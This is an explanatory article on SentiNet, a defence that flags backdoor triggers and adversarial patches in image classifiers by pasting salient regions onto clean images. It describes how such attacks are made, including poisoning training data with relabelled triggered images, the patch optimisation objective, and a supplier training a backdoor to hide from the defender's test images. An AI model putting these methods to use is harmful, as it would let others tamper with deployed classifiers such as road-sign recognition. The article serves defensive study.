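# SentiNet: detecting patch triggers by pasting salient image regions onto clean images

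## What SentiNet is for and what it needs

SentiNet detects images that someone has altered with a small patch to control an image classifier's output. It runs alongside a classifier already in use, examines each incoming image, and either lets it through or flags it. One test case in *SentiNet* (2018), by Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, is a stop sign with a yellow flower sticker on it. A human driver would still recognize the stop sign, but the tested model classifies it as a warning sign because an attacker added mislabeled pictures of stop signs with flowers to its training data. The same model normally classifies stop signs without the sticker correctly.

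*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced this attack on road signs. Gu and colleagues tried a yellow square, a bomb and a flower as triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the foot of the sign. Their models misread stop signs as speed-limit signs, whereas Chou and colleagues describe a stop sign misread as a warning sign. A car that relied on either reading could drive through the junction without stopping. The flower model misread 93.7% of the stop signs that carried the flower. It scored 90.2% on clean photographs, against 90.0% for an honestly trained model, so a buyer who tested it only on normal road photographs would have had no reason to reject it.

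An image classifier is a function F that takes an image's pixel values, x, and returns a list of probabilities, y = F(x). The list has one probability for each of the M classes, and they add up to one. The model's label for the image is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The label can be wrong even when confidence is high. For example, Gu and colleagues stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign and photographed it, and a model they had tampered with labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

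### The attacks

SentiNet addresses attacks that reach the classifier by three routes: poisoned training data, altered weights, and patches that fool a model nobody has touched.

Gu and colleagues put the flower into the road-sign model by poisoning its training data. They pasted the flower onto copies of training images at a size that matched the sign, changed the labels on the copies, and trained the network on the enlarged set. The network had to fit the false labels along with the true ones, and the easiest way was to learn the flower as a separate feature. A model altered in this way is called a backdoored model, and the pattern that makes it output the attacker's class is called the trigger. In one of their road-sign models, they found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. In their experiments with handwritten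 digits, the attack already worked when doctored images made up 10% of the training data. Attackers have this opportunity because training a large network is expensive, so many users pay somebody else to do it or download a finished model, and either supplier could be the attacker.

An attacker can also alter the weights of a finished model without seeing its training data. *STRIP* (2019), which proposes a rival detector, describes how Liu and colleagues did this in an earlier attack. They worked backwards from the model to synthesise stand-in training data. They then designed a trigger that activated chosen neurons as strongly as possible, and retrained the model on the stand-in data so that those neurons led to the attacker's class. Because the trigger already had a strong effect on the network, they needed fewer doctored samples.

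The remaining route leaves the model alone. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, photographed a banana on a table, and an ordinary classifier labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. They put a printed sticker next to the banana and the label became "toaster", with 99% confidence. To make the sticker they started from an arbitrary patch and adjusted its pixels, step by step, to raise

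E[ log Pr(target class | image with the patch applied) ],

where the average E runs over many training images and over random positions, sizes and rotations of the patch. Averaging over positions and rotations makes the patch survive being photographed at an angle, and averaging over images makes it work whatever else is in the scene. Brown and colleagues offer an explanation for why such a thing should exist at all. A photograph may show several objects, but in training only one label counts as correct, so the network learns to pick out the most conspicuous object. The patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. As a control they pasted in a picture of an actual toaster, and it did far worse than the patch.

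In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) distinguish backdoor attacks, which plant a behaviour in the model during training and activate it later with a trigger, from evasion attacks, which act only when the model is in use. The flower belongs to a backdoor attack and the toaster sticker to an evasion attack. Defences often handle only one kind, and Gu and colleagues give a reason to expect this. An adversarial patch exploits something like a bug in a model that hasn't been tampered with, whereas a backdoor uses the network's ordinary ability to recognise a feature and respond to it, so fixing the bug would leave the backdoor in place.

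### The idea

In both the flower and the toaster sticker attacks, a small region overrides everything else in the picture, and it does so in almost any picture. The workshop version of *SentiNet* calls such attacks localized, because they stay within a small, connected part of the image, and universal, because the attacker makes them once and reuses them on many different images. The attacker may change the pixels in that region as much as they like, so a person can usually see the patch. That doesn't help where no one is looking, and Brown and colleagues also showed that they could disguise a patch as a tie-dye peace sign and keep much of its effect.

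A universal patch, one that forces a class on any picture, is useful to an attacker who does not know in advance which street or table the camera will see. Universality also lets the defender detect the patch by cutting the suspect region out of the incoming image, pasting it onto other pictures, and checking whether it forces the same class on them. The octagonal outline and white lettering of a genuine stop sign also drive the model's prediction, but a small piece of a genuine sign pasted onto a picture of something else should seldom change the answer. The defender therefore does not need a description of the attack or a theory of how the attacker made the patch. Chou and colleagues argue that an attacker who weakens the patch to pass this test also weakens the attack.

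In the road-sign case, Gu and colleagues put their trigger only on stop signs when they aimed at a single class. According to *STRIP*, a backdoor trained this way generally works on other images too, unless the attacker also trains the model on triggered images from other classes with their correct labels. This extra training makes the trigger source-specific.

The paper's subtitle changed to reflect this idea more closely. Chou and colleagues posted the paper online on 2 December 2018 with the subtitle "Detecting Physical Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems". The reference list of *STRIP* gives that early version a fourth author, Dan Boneh. They revised it in March and May 2020, by which time the subtitle referred to "Localized Universal Attacks". They also published a seven-page version under the new title that year and presented it on 21 May at IEEE's *3rd Deep Learning and Security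 Workshop* (2020), held alongside the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The short version reports tests only on adversarial patches, and the backdoor results are in the longer version.

The second title is more exact. An attack can be physical without being universal. Brown and colleagues mention adversarial glasses that fooled face recognition but were fitted to one attacker's face. There is no particular reason to expect such glasses to work on anyone else, and so no particular reason to expect the pasting test to catch them. SentiNet also isn't limited to physical attacks, since it can test a patch that exists only as pixels in a file just as well as a printed one.

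### The procedure in outline

SentiNet computes a heatmap, a coarse map of how much each part of the image raises the score of the predicted class, and cuts out the most important part as a candidate region. It pastes that region onto clean test images and records the fooled rate, the share of them that the model now assigns to the same class as the original input. Because a large region could change the prediction just by hiding what is beneath it, SentiNet also covers the same place with an inert patch, such as random noise, and records the model's average confidence. It then compares both measurements with those from inputs known to be clean, and flags an image that falls too far outside their usual range.

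SentiNet checks images one at a time while the classifier is in use. Other defences work earlier. Neural Cleanse, which *STRIP* discusses, examines the model before deployment and searches for a class that unusually small changes can make the model assign to every image. SentiNet does not remove a backdoor, and because it examines images rather than the model, the owner of a backdoored model will learn of the backdoor only when someone shows the camera the trigger.

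Chou and colleagues assume a strong attacker who knows that SentiNet is running and how each part works, and can design the patch accordingly. The main restriction is that the attacker controls only the small region that holds the patch and cannot add noise to the rest of the image. This seems a fair assumption for a sticker on a road sign, but much less so for a service that accepts uploaded image files, because there the attacker can edit every pixel.

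### What the defender must have

The defender can do without any example of the attack and without retraining the classifier. The requirements that remain are these:

- The model itself, with access to its gradients, which measure how the score for a class changes when values inside the network change. SentiNet computes its heatmaps with a gradient-based method called Grad-CAM. A comparison table in *STRIP* lists SentiNet as a "black-box" method, meaning one that does not look at the model's inner neurons, but Grad-CAM reads the network's internal feature maps, so the label is wrong by the table's own definition. A customer who rents a classifier over the internet and gets back only labels could not run SentiNet as its authors describe it.
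- Clean test images, about a hundred of them in the authors' experiments. The workshop version remarks that such images often come with a deployed model. If the supplier of the model is the suspect, though, the defender would do better to collect their own. *STRIP* counts it as a drawback that these images need correct labels. The published algorithm hardly uses them, since it only compares the model's answer on each pasted image with its answer on the original input. Labels would mainly help to leave out test images that belonged to that class to begin with.
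- An inert patch that favours no class. The defender can choose it after the model's training is over and can check how the model responds to it, which makes it harder for an attacker who did the training to prepare for it.
- Measurements from clean inputs, against which to judge new ones. Fitting a curve to these is a small statistical task compared with training a second neural network, which several older detectors require.
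- Time. With a hundred clean test images, each candidate region costs two hundred extra predictions, a hundred with the region pasted on and a hundred with the inert patch, and one input can yield several candidate regions. The comparison table in *STRIP* puts SentiNet's time overhead at "moderate", against "low" for STRIP itself. How much the delay matters depends on the use: a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in every second that it waits for an answer.

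### Counting the errors

Two rates measure the accuracy of a detector of this kind. The true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Some papers report these rates in other forms. *STRIP* gives a false acceptance rate, which is 100% minus the true positive rate, and a false rejection rate, which is the same as the false positive rate. The workshop version of *SentiNet* gives a true negative rate, which is 100% minus the false positive rate.

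Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flagged every image would have a perfect true positive rate. Even together, the two rates don't account for how rare attacks are. If a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% checks images of 10,000 signs, 20 of which carry a trigger, it catches 19 of the 20. It also flags 499 of the 9,980 clean signs, so fewer than one in 25 alarms is real. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the car just slows down and checks the sign again, 499 false alarms may be acceptable. If a person has to inspect each flagged image, they may well stop looking carefully long before they have seen all 19 real triggers.

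## Finding the region that drives the prediction

SentiNet's first stage takes an image and produces a few masks, each marking the pixels of one candidate region. On a clean photograph of a dog, the masks usually cover some part of the dog.

### Naming the other classes in the picture

A sticker that makes the model classify a stop sign as a warning sign leaves most of the stop sign visible, so a piece of the image without the sticker should still get the correct label. Chou and colleagues use this to find the other classes in the image, which they need later to trim the mask. They split the image into segments, run the classifier on each one, discard the segments that get the same class as the whole image, and keep the k classes predicted with the highest confidence among the rest.

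SentiNet splits the image into segments with selective search, which Uijlings, van de Sande and colleagues (2013) developed in *Selective Search for Object Recognition*. The algorithm starts from many small regions of similar pixels and scores how alike each pair of neighbours is. It merges the most similar pair, rescores the merged region against its neighbours, and repeats until a single region covers the whole image. Every region, from the small starting ones to the whole image, counts as a segment.

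The similarity score combines colour, texture, size and fit. The size term for regions a and b is

1 − (size(a) + size(b)) / size(image),

which favours merging small regions early and so stops one growing region from swallowing its neighbours one by one. The fit term favours pairs that fill each other's gaps, such as a wheel enclosed by a car. Uijlings and colleagues combine several measures because no single one works everywhere: colour separates two cats whose fur has the same texture, but only texture separates a chameleon from the leaves around it. They also repeat the procedure in several colour spaces and pool the results. With about 10,000 locations per image, they covered 99% of the objects in a standard detection dataset. The algorithm uses no information about classes, which suits a defender who cannot predict what will appear in front of the camera.

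Chou and colleagues suggest setting k slightly above the typical number of classes per image in the dataset. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has about 1.5 classes per image, so they set k to 2. Their published algorithm collects pairs of a class and a confidence, and read literally, it could fill both places with two segments of the same dog. Merging the duplicates first would prevent this.

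A sliding window can also split an image, by cutting out squares at regular steps. This saves time only if the squares are large, and a large square is more likely to contain several classes. Neural networks that propose regions can take as little as 0.02 seconds per image, but Chou and colleagues reject them because an attacker can control the position and size of the proposed regions with small changes to the pixels. They accept selective search as the safer choice, although it takes up most of SentiNet's running time.

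### Computing the heatmap

SentiNet uses the selective search segments only to identify the other classes. To locate the evidence for each class, it applies Grad-CAM to the whole image, once for the predicted class and once for each of the k others. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM to show people which part of an image a convolutional network had relied on. Each layer of such a network produces a stack of feature maps. A feature map is a small grid whose cells measure how strongly one learned pattern, such as an ear or a wheel, appears in the matching part of the image.

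Some of these patterns matter to a given class and others don't. Grad-CAM gives the n-th feature map, A_n, a weight for class c:

α_n = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y_c / ∂A_n(i, j)

Here Z is the number of cells in the map, and y_c is the model's score for class c before it converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient ∂y_c / ∂A_n(i, j) is the rate at which the score rises with the value in cell (i, j), and α_n is its mean over the whole map. The heatmap is then

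L_c = ReLU( Σ_n α_n A_n ),

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero.

Both formulas depend on whether they use a class's raw score or its probability. *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models*, part of the documentation for the Grad-CAM library pytorch_grad_cam, explains why people normally use the raw score. Evidence against one class raises the probabilities of the others, so a region could look important for "remote control" just because it counts against "cat". The ReLU similarly removes negative cells, which tend to belong to other objects in the picture. When Selvaraju and colleagues left it out, their error rate at locating objects in ImageNet photographs rose from 59.65% to 74.98%.

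A layer with two feature maps of four cells each is enough to show the arithmetic. Let A_1 = [[4, 0], [0, 0]] and A_2 = [[0, 1], [1, 2]], where each inner bracket is a row. If the gradients over A_1 are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, their mean gives α_1 = 0.5. Let α_2 be 0.1. The weighted sum is

0.5 × [[4, 0], [0, 0]] + 0.1 × [[0, 1], [1, 2]] = [[2, 0.1], [0.1, 0.2]].

No cell is negative, so the ReLU changes nothing. SentiNet then turns the heatmap into a mask by keeping the cells whose values are at least 15% of the maximum. Here the maximum is 2 and the cut-off is 0.3, so the mask keeps only the top-left cell. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that cell would cover a square of 112 by 112 pixels.

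Lowering the cut-off to 8% of the maximum would put it at 0.16 and also include the bottom-right cell. Too low a cut-off includes more of the surroundings, while too high a cut-off may remove part of the trigger. Because the cut-off is a share of the maximum, some cell will always pass it unless the heatmap is zero everywhere. Weak evidence therefore produces a mask just as strong evidence does, so we cannot distinguish a clean image from an attacked one by the masks alone.

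Chou and colleagues give no reason for choosing 15%. Selvaraju and colleagues had used the same value to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs with VGG-16, a standard convolutional network. The network's top class was right for about 70% of the images, and both the class and the box were right for about 43%, so the box was right for about 61% of the images it classified correctly. Those boxes enclosed whole objects, which can fill half the frame, and the same setting may not suit a trigger as small as a sticker.

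### Trimming the mask

Grad-CAM marks everything that raises the score for a class, and the trigger is seldom the only thing that does. *SentiNet* illustrates this with a face-recognition model that outputs the wrong person's name whenever a small square appears in the corner of the photograph. The mask for the wrong person covers both the square and the face, presumably because eyes and a mouth raise the score of every person the model can recognize, at least slightly.

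Pasting the whole region covered by the main mask onto another portrait would hide the second person's face, which might cause a wrong prediction even if the trigger had no effect. SentiNet therefore computes a mask for each of the k other classes and removes its overlap with the main mask. Suppose the heatmap is 4 by 4, the face fills the four middle cells, and the trigger sits in a corner cell. The main mask, computed for the wrong person, covers all five cells. The mask for the real person covers the middle four, so subtracting it leaves only the corner.

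This only works if Grad-CAM can find an object that the model failed to recognise. Grad-CAM did so in an example from Selvaraju and colleagues, who added faint noise to a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 was more than 99.99% confident that it showed an airliner. The heatmaps for the dog and the cat still highlighted the right animals, although the model gave both classes a probability of almost zero. But the noise covered the whole picture, whereas a patch might compete with the object for the network's response.

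SentiNet subtracts each of the other classes' masks from the main mask separately. If the main mask extends over a dog and a cat, one candidate region excludes the dog and another excludes the cat, but none excludes both. The mask for another class may also cover part of the trigger, and subtracting it then removes that part from the candidate region. SentiNet keeps the untrimmed mask as a candidate too, so a bad subtraction cannot remove the trigger from consideration. With k = 2, this gives three candidate regions per image.

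### Why a coarse heatmap spoils the mask

A heatmap has only as many cells as the feature maps used to compute it. Selvaraju and colleagues report that the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 is 14 by 14, so each cell is 16 pixels wide on a 224 by 224 image. When they used these heatmaps to help train a network that outlines objects, it missed some bicycles, and they suspect that their frames were too thin for the grid.

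Chou and colleagues attribute their weakest result, on the road-sign model with the flower sticker, to a coarse heatmap. That model's heatmap came from a 12 by 12 layer, whereas the face-recognition model's came from a 16 by 16 layer. They argue that the coarser masks included parts of the sign unrelated to the flower, which made both of the measurements that follow less clear. This is plausible, but they did not test it by running the same model with a finer layer. The difference in resolution is also modest, since a cell covers 0.7% of the picture in the coarser grid and 0.4% in the finer one. The trigger's position may matter as much, because the flower is on the stop sign itself, right beside the evidence for the true class, while the face model's trigger is in a corner.

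The effect is much larger on small images. Many backdoor experiments use images of 32 by 32 pixels, which a 4 by 4 feature map divides into cells of 8 by 8 pixels. A 3 by 3 trigger inside one cell covers 9 of its 64 pixels, so even a perfect heatmap would return a candidate region that is 86% background. If the trigger straddles the point where four cells meet, and all four pass the cut-off, the region grows to 256 pixels, a quarter of the image.

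Smoothly enlarging the heatmap to the size of the image, as people usually do for display, adds no detail and can make the mask bigger. If a single hot cell in the interior of that 4 by 4 map is surrounded by zeros, standard bilinear enlargement spreads its value into the neighbouring cells, and a 15% cut-off applied afterwards keeps roughly 150 pixels instead of 64. Applying the cut-off first and then enlarging the mask avoids this.

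An earlier layer would give a finer grid, since convolutional networks shrink their feature maps with depth, but earlier layers respond more to edges and textures than to whole objects. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the heatmap for a cat became steadily worse as they moved to earlier layers. A trigger may be easier to find than a cat. In *Explainability Matters* (2021), which examines backdoored models for medical images, the heatmap from a middle layer moved to the trigger in the centre of the picture. That was only one example image, but it suggests that a defender should try more than one layer.

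### How often the heatmap finds a trigger

Grad-CAM uses gradients to estimate how important each part of an image is to the prediction. A slower, more direct method is to cover one part of the image at a time and measure how far the score drops. Selvaraju and colleagues compared the two methods on 2,510 photographs and found a rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 would mean that both ranked the parts of the image in the same order. This agreement is weak, though it was clearly better than that of two of the three rival methods tested and slightly better than that of the third.

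Backdoors allow a stricter test, because the experimenter knows exactly which pixels caused the wrong answer. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, planted triggers in 36 ImageNet models and checked seven heatmap methods against them. They drew a box around the hot area of each heatmap and divided the overlap between the box and the trigger by the total area the two covered, so a perfect match scores 1. With grey squares 20 to 60 pixels wide as triggers, Grad-CAM averaged between 0.17 and 0.42 on VGG-16. On ResNet-50, another common convolutional network, it scored 0.16 for the smallest square in the corner and 0.74 for the largest.

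A low score can mean that the box was too big or that it was in the wrong place, and the second is worse for SentiNet. Lin and colleagues also replaced the contents of the box with the original pixels and counted how often the right label came back. For the smallest corner square on ResNet-50, it came back every time despite the score of 0.16, so the box evidently contained the trigger and much else. For a trigger of 20 by 20 pixels, that score corresponds to a box of about 50 by 50, and SentiNet can often still work with a region like that. On VGG-16, with a 40-pixel square in the corner, the right label came back for only 13% of the images, so most of the boxes had missed the pixels that mattered. Pasting a region onto other images cannot reveal the trigger if the region does not contain it.

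Chou and colleagues had far less trouble with VGG-16. Their attackers had optimised the patches to excite the network as strongly as possible, whereas a plain grey square has only the influence it gained in training. Lin and colleagues also found their boxes by tracing edges in the heatmap rather than with a 15% cut-off. Their figures are therefore more useful as a warning about weaker triggers than as an estimate of how often SentiNet fails. Even if attackers don't try to shrink or move the heatmap, a defender can't assume that Grad-CAM will easily find every trigger.

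### Vision transformers

Chou and colleagues present SentiNet as a defence for convolutional networks. Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps. A vision transformer cuts the image into square tiles and represents each tile by a list of numbers called a token. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every token with information from all the others. Many of these models add a class token, which does not represent any tile, and compute the final scores from that token alone.

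To run Grad-CAM on such a model, people rearrange its tokens into feature maps. In an example from pytorch_grad_cam, the model has 145 tokens of 384 numbers each. The user drops the class token and lays the other 144 out in a 12 by 12 grid, in the order of their tiles, which gives 384 feature maps. The formulas then apply as before. The weak point is the assumption that a token still describes its own tile, since after many rounds of attention it may hold information from anywhere in the picture.

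The choice of layer can also ruin the heatmap. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) describes using a normalisation layer in the network's last block as common practice. But some layers in that block are unusable, according to MMPretrain's *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization*. If the model classifies from the class token, the other tokens cannot affect the score after the last attention layer, so their gradients are zero and a heatmap weighted by them is blank. The pytorch_grad_cam recipe for a standard vision transformer avoids this by using the output of the second-to-last block.

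In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) identify six places in each layer from which to read the tokens and two ways to weight them. A common model with twelve layers therefore allows 144 versions of Grad-CAM, before counting maps of raw attention. On a photograph of a terrier, some versions highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some came out almost inverted. Middle layers often gave more believable maps than the last one. Of the 175 papers they examined that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. Saying only that a detector "uses Grad-CAM" on a transformer thus leaves out most of what a reader would need to reproduce it.

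Other reported results are discouraging. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) found that most of the heatmaps it produced in this way had no visible connection to the image. Cheng and colleagues (2025) show an example where Grad-CAM fails to highlight the target, which they attribute partly to the class token.

A method built for transformers may do better. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) used GradRollout, which multiplies attention weights by the gradients of the class score. They centered a trigger-sized square on the hottest point of each heatmap and measured its overlap with the trigger as Lin and colleagues did.

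| Model | Type | Heatmap method | Overlap with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | convolutional | Grad-CAM | 0.19 |
| ResNet-18 | convolutional | Grad-CAM | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | Grad-CAM | 0.04 |
| ViT-Base | transformer | GradRollout | 0.47 |
| PatchConv | transformer | GradRollout | 0.27 |
| CaiT | transformer | GradRollout | 0.66 |

Subramanya and colleagues attribute the difference to the architecture, because two other heatmap methods did no better than Grad-CAM on ResNet-18. But they did not run any one method on both kinds of network, so the effect of the model can't be separated from that of the heatmap method using the table. They also used an unusually hard attack. The poisoned training images had correct labels and no visible trigger, and the triggers were source-specific, whereas SentiNet targets universal attacks.

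SentiNet's pasting test needs only the model's predictions, so a defender protecting a transformer could keep the test and replace Grad-CAM with GradRollout. They can check their chosen method beforehand by making an adversarial patch for their own model, sticking it onto clean images at known positions, and counting how often the mask covers the patch.

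## Pasting the region onto clean images and taking two measurements

SentiNet takes two measurements of each candidate region. It pastes the region onto the clean test images to measure the fooled rate, and covers the same place with an inert patch to measure the inert-patch confidence.

### The fooled rate

The region keeps the size, shape and position that it had in the original input. Let x be the input, c the class that the model gave it, and m the mask, which is 1 at every pixel of the candidate region and 0 everywhere else. If t_i is the i-th clean test image, the pasted image is

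r_i = m · x + (1 − m) · t_i,

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Inside the mask the pixels come from the input, and outside it they come from the test image. For N clean test images,

fooled rate = (number of images r_i that the model assigns to class c) / N.

The published algorithm returns the count and leaves out the division, which makes no difference as long as N stays the same.

The text of the workshop version of *SentiNet* describes this measurement more loosely, as how often the pasted region causes a misclassification. That would include a picture of a bus that the model labels "truck" because a piece of stop sign now hides its windows. The algorithm counts only the images that the model assigns to class c. This narrower count suits the purpose better, since the attacks in question force one particular class. The algorithm also does not use the model's confidence, so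 a test image assigned to class c with 40% confidence counts as much as one assigned with 99%.

### Why the fooled rate is not enough

Pasting a harmless object onto another picture seldom changes the label if the object is small, but often does if it is large. Suppose the candidate region is a dog that fills most of the frame. Pasted onto a photograph of a teapot, it covers the teapot, so the model reasonably labels the result "dog". The count goes up by one even though there was no attack.

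SentiNet measures the hiding separately, by replacing the contents of the region with an inert patch q. The covered image is

h_i = m · q + (1 − m) · t_i,

and the second measurement is

inert-patch confidence = (1/N) Σ_i max_k F_k(h_i),

where F_k is the model's probability for class k, so the maximum is its confidence.

The model usually remains confident if the covered area is small or off to one side, because the object in the test image stays visible, but confidence usually falls if the area covers the object. People tend to put the subject of a photograph near the middle, so a square there will hide more of it than the same square in a corner.

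With an inert patch, the highest average confidence to expect is the model's average on the uncovered clean test images. If that average is 0.80, a confidence of 0.78 with the patch means that the region hides very little. The same 0.78 would mean that the region hides much more if the model averaged 0.97 on the uncovered images.

### Three invented inputs

The numbers below are invented, and assume 100 clean test images.

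| Candidate region | Test images fooled | Inert-patch confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small trigger | 96 | 0.92 |
| Small harmless object | 5 | 0.93 |
| Large harmless object | 60 | 0.35 |

SentiNet plots each input as a point, with inert-patch confidence on the horizontal axis and the fooled rate on the vertical axis. The small trigger is in the upper right corner and the small harmless object is in the lower right. The large harmless object is well to the left and a little above the middle.

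The fooled rate alone can't reliably separate triggers from large harmless objects. A 50% threshold would flag both the trigger and the large object. Raising it to 80% would avoid flagging this object, but a still larger one might fool 85 images. Inert-patch confidence alone is no better, because it is nearly the same for the small trigger (0.92) and the small harmless object (0.93).

The two measurements together reveal the trigger. Pasting it changes almost every prediction, but noise in the same place changes very little, so its effect must come from what the region contains. The large object also changes many predictions, but noise of that size also lowers the model's confidence, so hiding the image beneath could account for much of the object's effect. SentiNet fits a curve to clean inputs to separate ordinary combinations of the two measurements from suspicious ones. A very large trigger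 would lie near the top left of the plot, close to the large harmless objects, so patch size limits the method.

### How many clean test images to use

A later reimplementation of SentiNet, described in *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023), kept the original hundred clean test images as its default.

The fooled rate is an estimate from a sample. If a region would fool a share p of all suitable images, the standard error of the rate measured on N of them is

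√( p(1 − p) / N ).

For a true rate of 90% and 100 images, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. About two in three measurements would fall between 87% and 93%, and about 19 in 20 between 84% and 96%. Halving the error takes four times as many predictions, so it would be 6 points with 25 images and 1.5 points with 400. The error is largest for rates near 50%, where it reaches 5 points with 100 images.

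The average confidence has a similar error, equal to the standard deviation of the individual confidences divided by √N. Confidences lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is at most about 0.5, and with 100 images the error is at most about 0.05.

For the first two inputs in the table, ten test images would nearly always be enough to tell a true rate of 96% from one of 5%. The extra images help with inputs near the boundary, such as a fairly large object in a clean photograph, where a difference of a few percentage points determines whether SentiNet raises a false alarm.

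The standard error also overstates the problem somewhat if the defender uses the same hundred images throughout, because it measures how much a rate would vary if the defender drew a new hundred. The model's prediction is easier to change on some test images than on others, and a set with many such images will raise the fooled rates of both clean and attacked inputs. The defender compares each new input with clean inputs measured on the same set, so part of the error cancels.

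### Which classes the test images come from

When a test image already belongs to class c, pasting a harmless region of another class-c image onto it often leaves its label unchanged. The algorithm still counts the test image as fooled.

With ten equally common classes, 10 of the 100 test images belong to class c, so even a region with no influence will score about 10%. This floor is lower when there are more classes, and it is negligible for ImageNet, which has a thousand. But Gu and colleagues trained their road-sign detector to recognize only three broad classes (stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs), so a balanced test set for that model would have a floor of about 33%.

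If s is the share of test images already in class c, and r is the share of the others that the region fools, the measured rate is roughly

s + (1 − s) r.

For a harmless region with r = 5%, the measured rate rises to 14.5% with ten balanced classes and 36.7% with three. For a trigger with r = 96%, it rises only to 96.4% and 97.3%. The gap between the region and the trigger therefore shrinks from 91 percentage points to about 82 with ten classes and about 61 with three.

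An unbalanced test set also makes the floor differ from class to class. If half the test images show speed-limit signs, every clean speed-limit sign starts at 50%, while a clean warning sign may start at 20%. Speed-limit signs then look more suspicious only because the defender collected more pictures of them.

The defender can fix this by leaving out the test images already in class c and dividing by the number that remain. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that Neural Cleanse does something similar, using only images from the other classes when it searches for small changes that lead to a given class. SentiNet could do the same without labels if the defender runs the model once on the untouched test images, stores its predictions, and skips the images assigned to c. With three balanced classes, about 67 of 100 images remain,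 and the standard error at a true rate of 90% grows from 3 to 3.7 percentage points. Starting with 150 images would bring it back to 3.

Even after this correction, the fooled rate depends on the mix of classes in the test images, because it is an average over those classes. For example, a source-specific trigger would fool the model only on test images from the trigger's chosen classes.

If the test images came with the model, a dishonest supplier could also have trained the model to ignore the trigger on them, by adding copies to the training data with the trigger pasted on and the correct labels kept. The fooled rate would then be low on the supplied images and high on other images.

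### Choosing the inert patch

The inert patch should hide what is beneath it and do nothing else. Chou and colleagues tried two patterns on the face-recognition model with altered weights. The true negative rate was 99.8% with random noise and 99.5% with a checkerboard, which on 400 clean faces means one false alarm with noise and two with the checkerboard. A difference of one face is too small to show which pattern is better, but the results suggest that both can work. Chou and colleagues apparently did not consider the choice critical, since they describe using a checkerboard in their video test but list random noise in the results table.

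Research on methods that explain a prediction by covering parts of the image gives more reason for care, because these methods also need a filling that doesn't influence the prediction. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and classified the results with ResNet-50. As they removed more squares, the predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once they had covered a quarter of the image, most of the new labels had little to do with what was still visible. The same thing happened with VGG-16, the network SentiNet used for adversarial patches. It also happened when Jain and colleagues gave every covered pixel a random colour, which is close to SentiNet's noise.

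SentiNet calculates inert-patch confidence from the top class, whatever that class is. Suppose noise completely covers a teapot and the model labels the picture "crossword puzzle" with 90% confidence. The inert-patch confidence is then 0.90, as if the noise had hidden nothing. A large harmless object could therefore fall on the right of the plane, near the triggers, and cause a false alarm.

The effect is probably smaller in SentiNet than in those experiments, because dozens of scattered black squares look a bit like a crossword, but SentiNet usually covers one connected area. Jain and colleagues also found less bias when they removed very large squares. Blurring the covered area reduced the bias, but they could still roughly make out what some fully blurred images showed, so a blurred patch would be a poor way to measure the effect of hiding that area.

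The inert patch can also lower confidence by more than hiding part of the image would on its own. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) trained a vision transformer to distinguish 196 kinds of car and then covered parts of the test photographs. Covering parts of a car with vegetation or rubble reduced accuracy much more than covering the same parts with plain grey. Heatmaps suggested that this was because the model kept attending to the visible parts of the car when the cover was grey, but attended to the vegetation and rubble when they were used instead. If noise has the same effect, a small trigger could get a low inert-patch confidence and look like a large object.

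That would favour plain grey over noise or a checkerboard. But Jain and colleagues found little difference on ResNet-50 between a uniform average colour and random pixels. The two studies used different kinds of network and differently shaped coverings, and the sharp edges of many small squares may have mattered more than what filled them. A defender can't settle this in general and has to test the patterns on the model being defended.

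Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give a formula that can serve as such a test. Let p_k be the share of clean test images that the model assigns to class k before anything covers them, and let p'_k be the share afterwards. The shift is

D = Σ_k p'_k log( p'_k / p_k ),

which is zero if the shares stay the same and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model assigns 25 of 100 test images to each of four classes. After the defender adds a small square of noise in the corner, the model assigns 70 to the first class and 10 to each of the others. With natural logarithms, D is 0.7 × log(2.8) + 3 × 0.1 × log(0.4), or about 0.45. Noise in a corner should hardly change the shares at all, so this pattern would be a bad choice. The formula breaks down if a class appears only after the covering, because p_k is then zero. This will happen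 often with a thousand classes and a hundred images, and the defender would do better just to list the commonest labels before and after.

The check should cover several patch sizes, because an inert patch that is harmless at sticker size may cause problems when it covers half the picture. Sridhar and colleagues trained a vision transformer on brain scans and found that blacking out parts of a scan pushed predictions towards "healthy" even when the tumour remained visible. In their experience, this bias grows with the share of the input that is missing.

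With a vision transformer, the defender can instead delete the tokens for the covered area. When Jain and colleagues did this, the predictions stayed spread fairly evenly over the classes. Where a region cut through a tile, they deleted the whole tile, so they removed slightly more than they intended. Deleting tokens could replace the inert patch in a version of SentiNet for transformers, but it does not work for the convolutional networks SentiNet was designed for, because they need a complete image.

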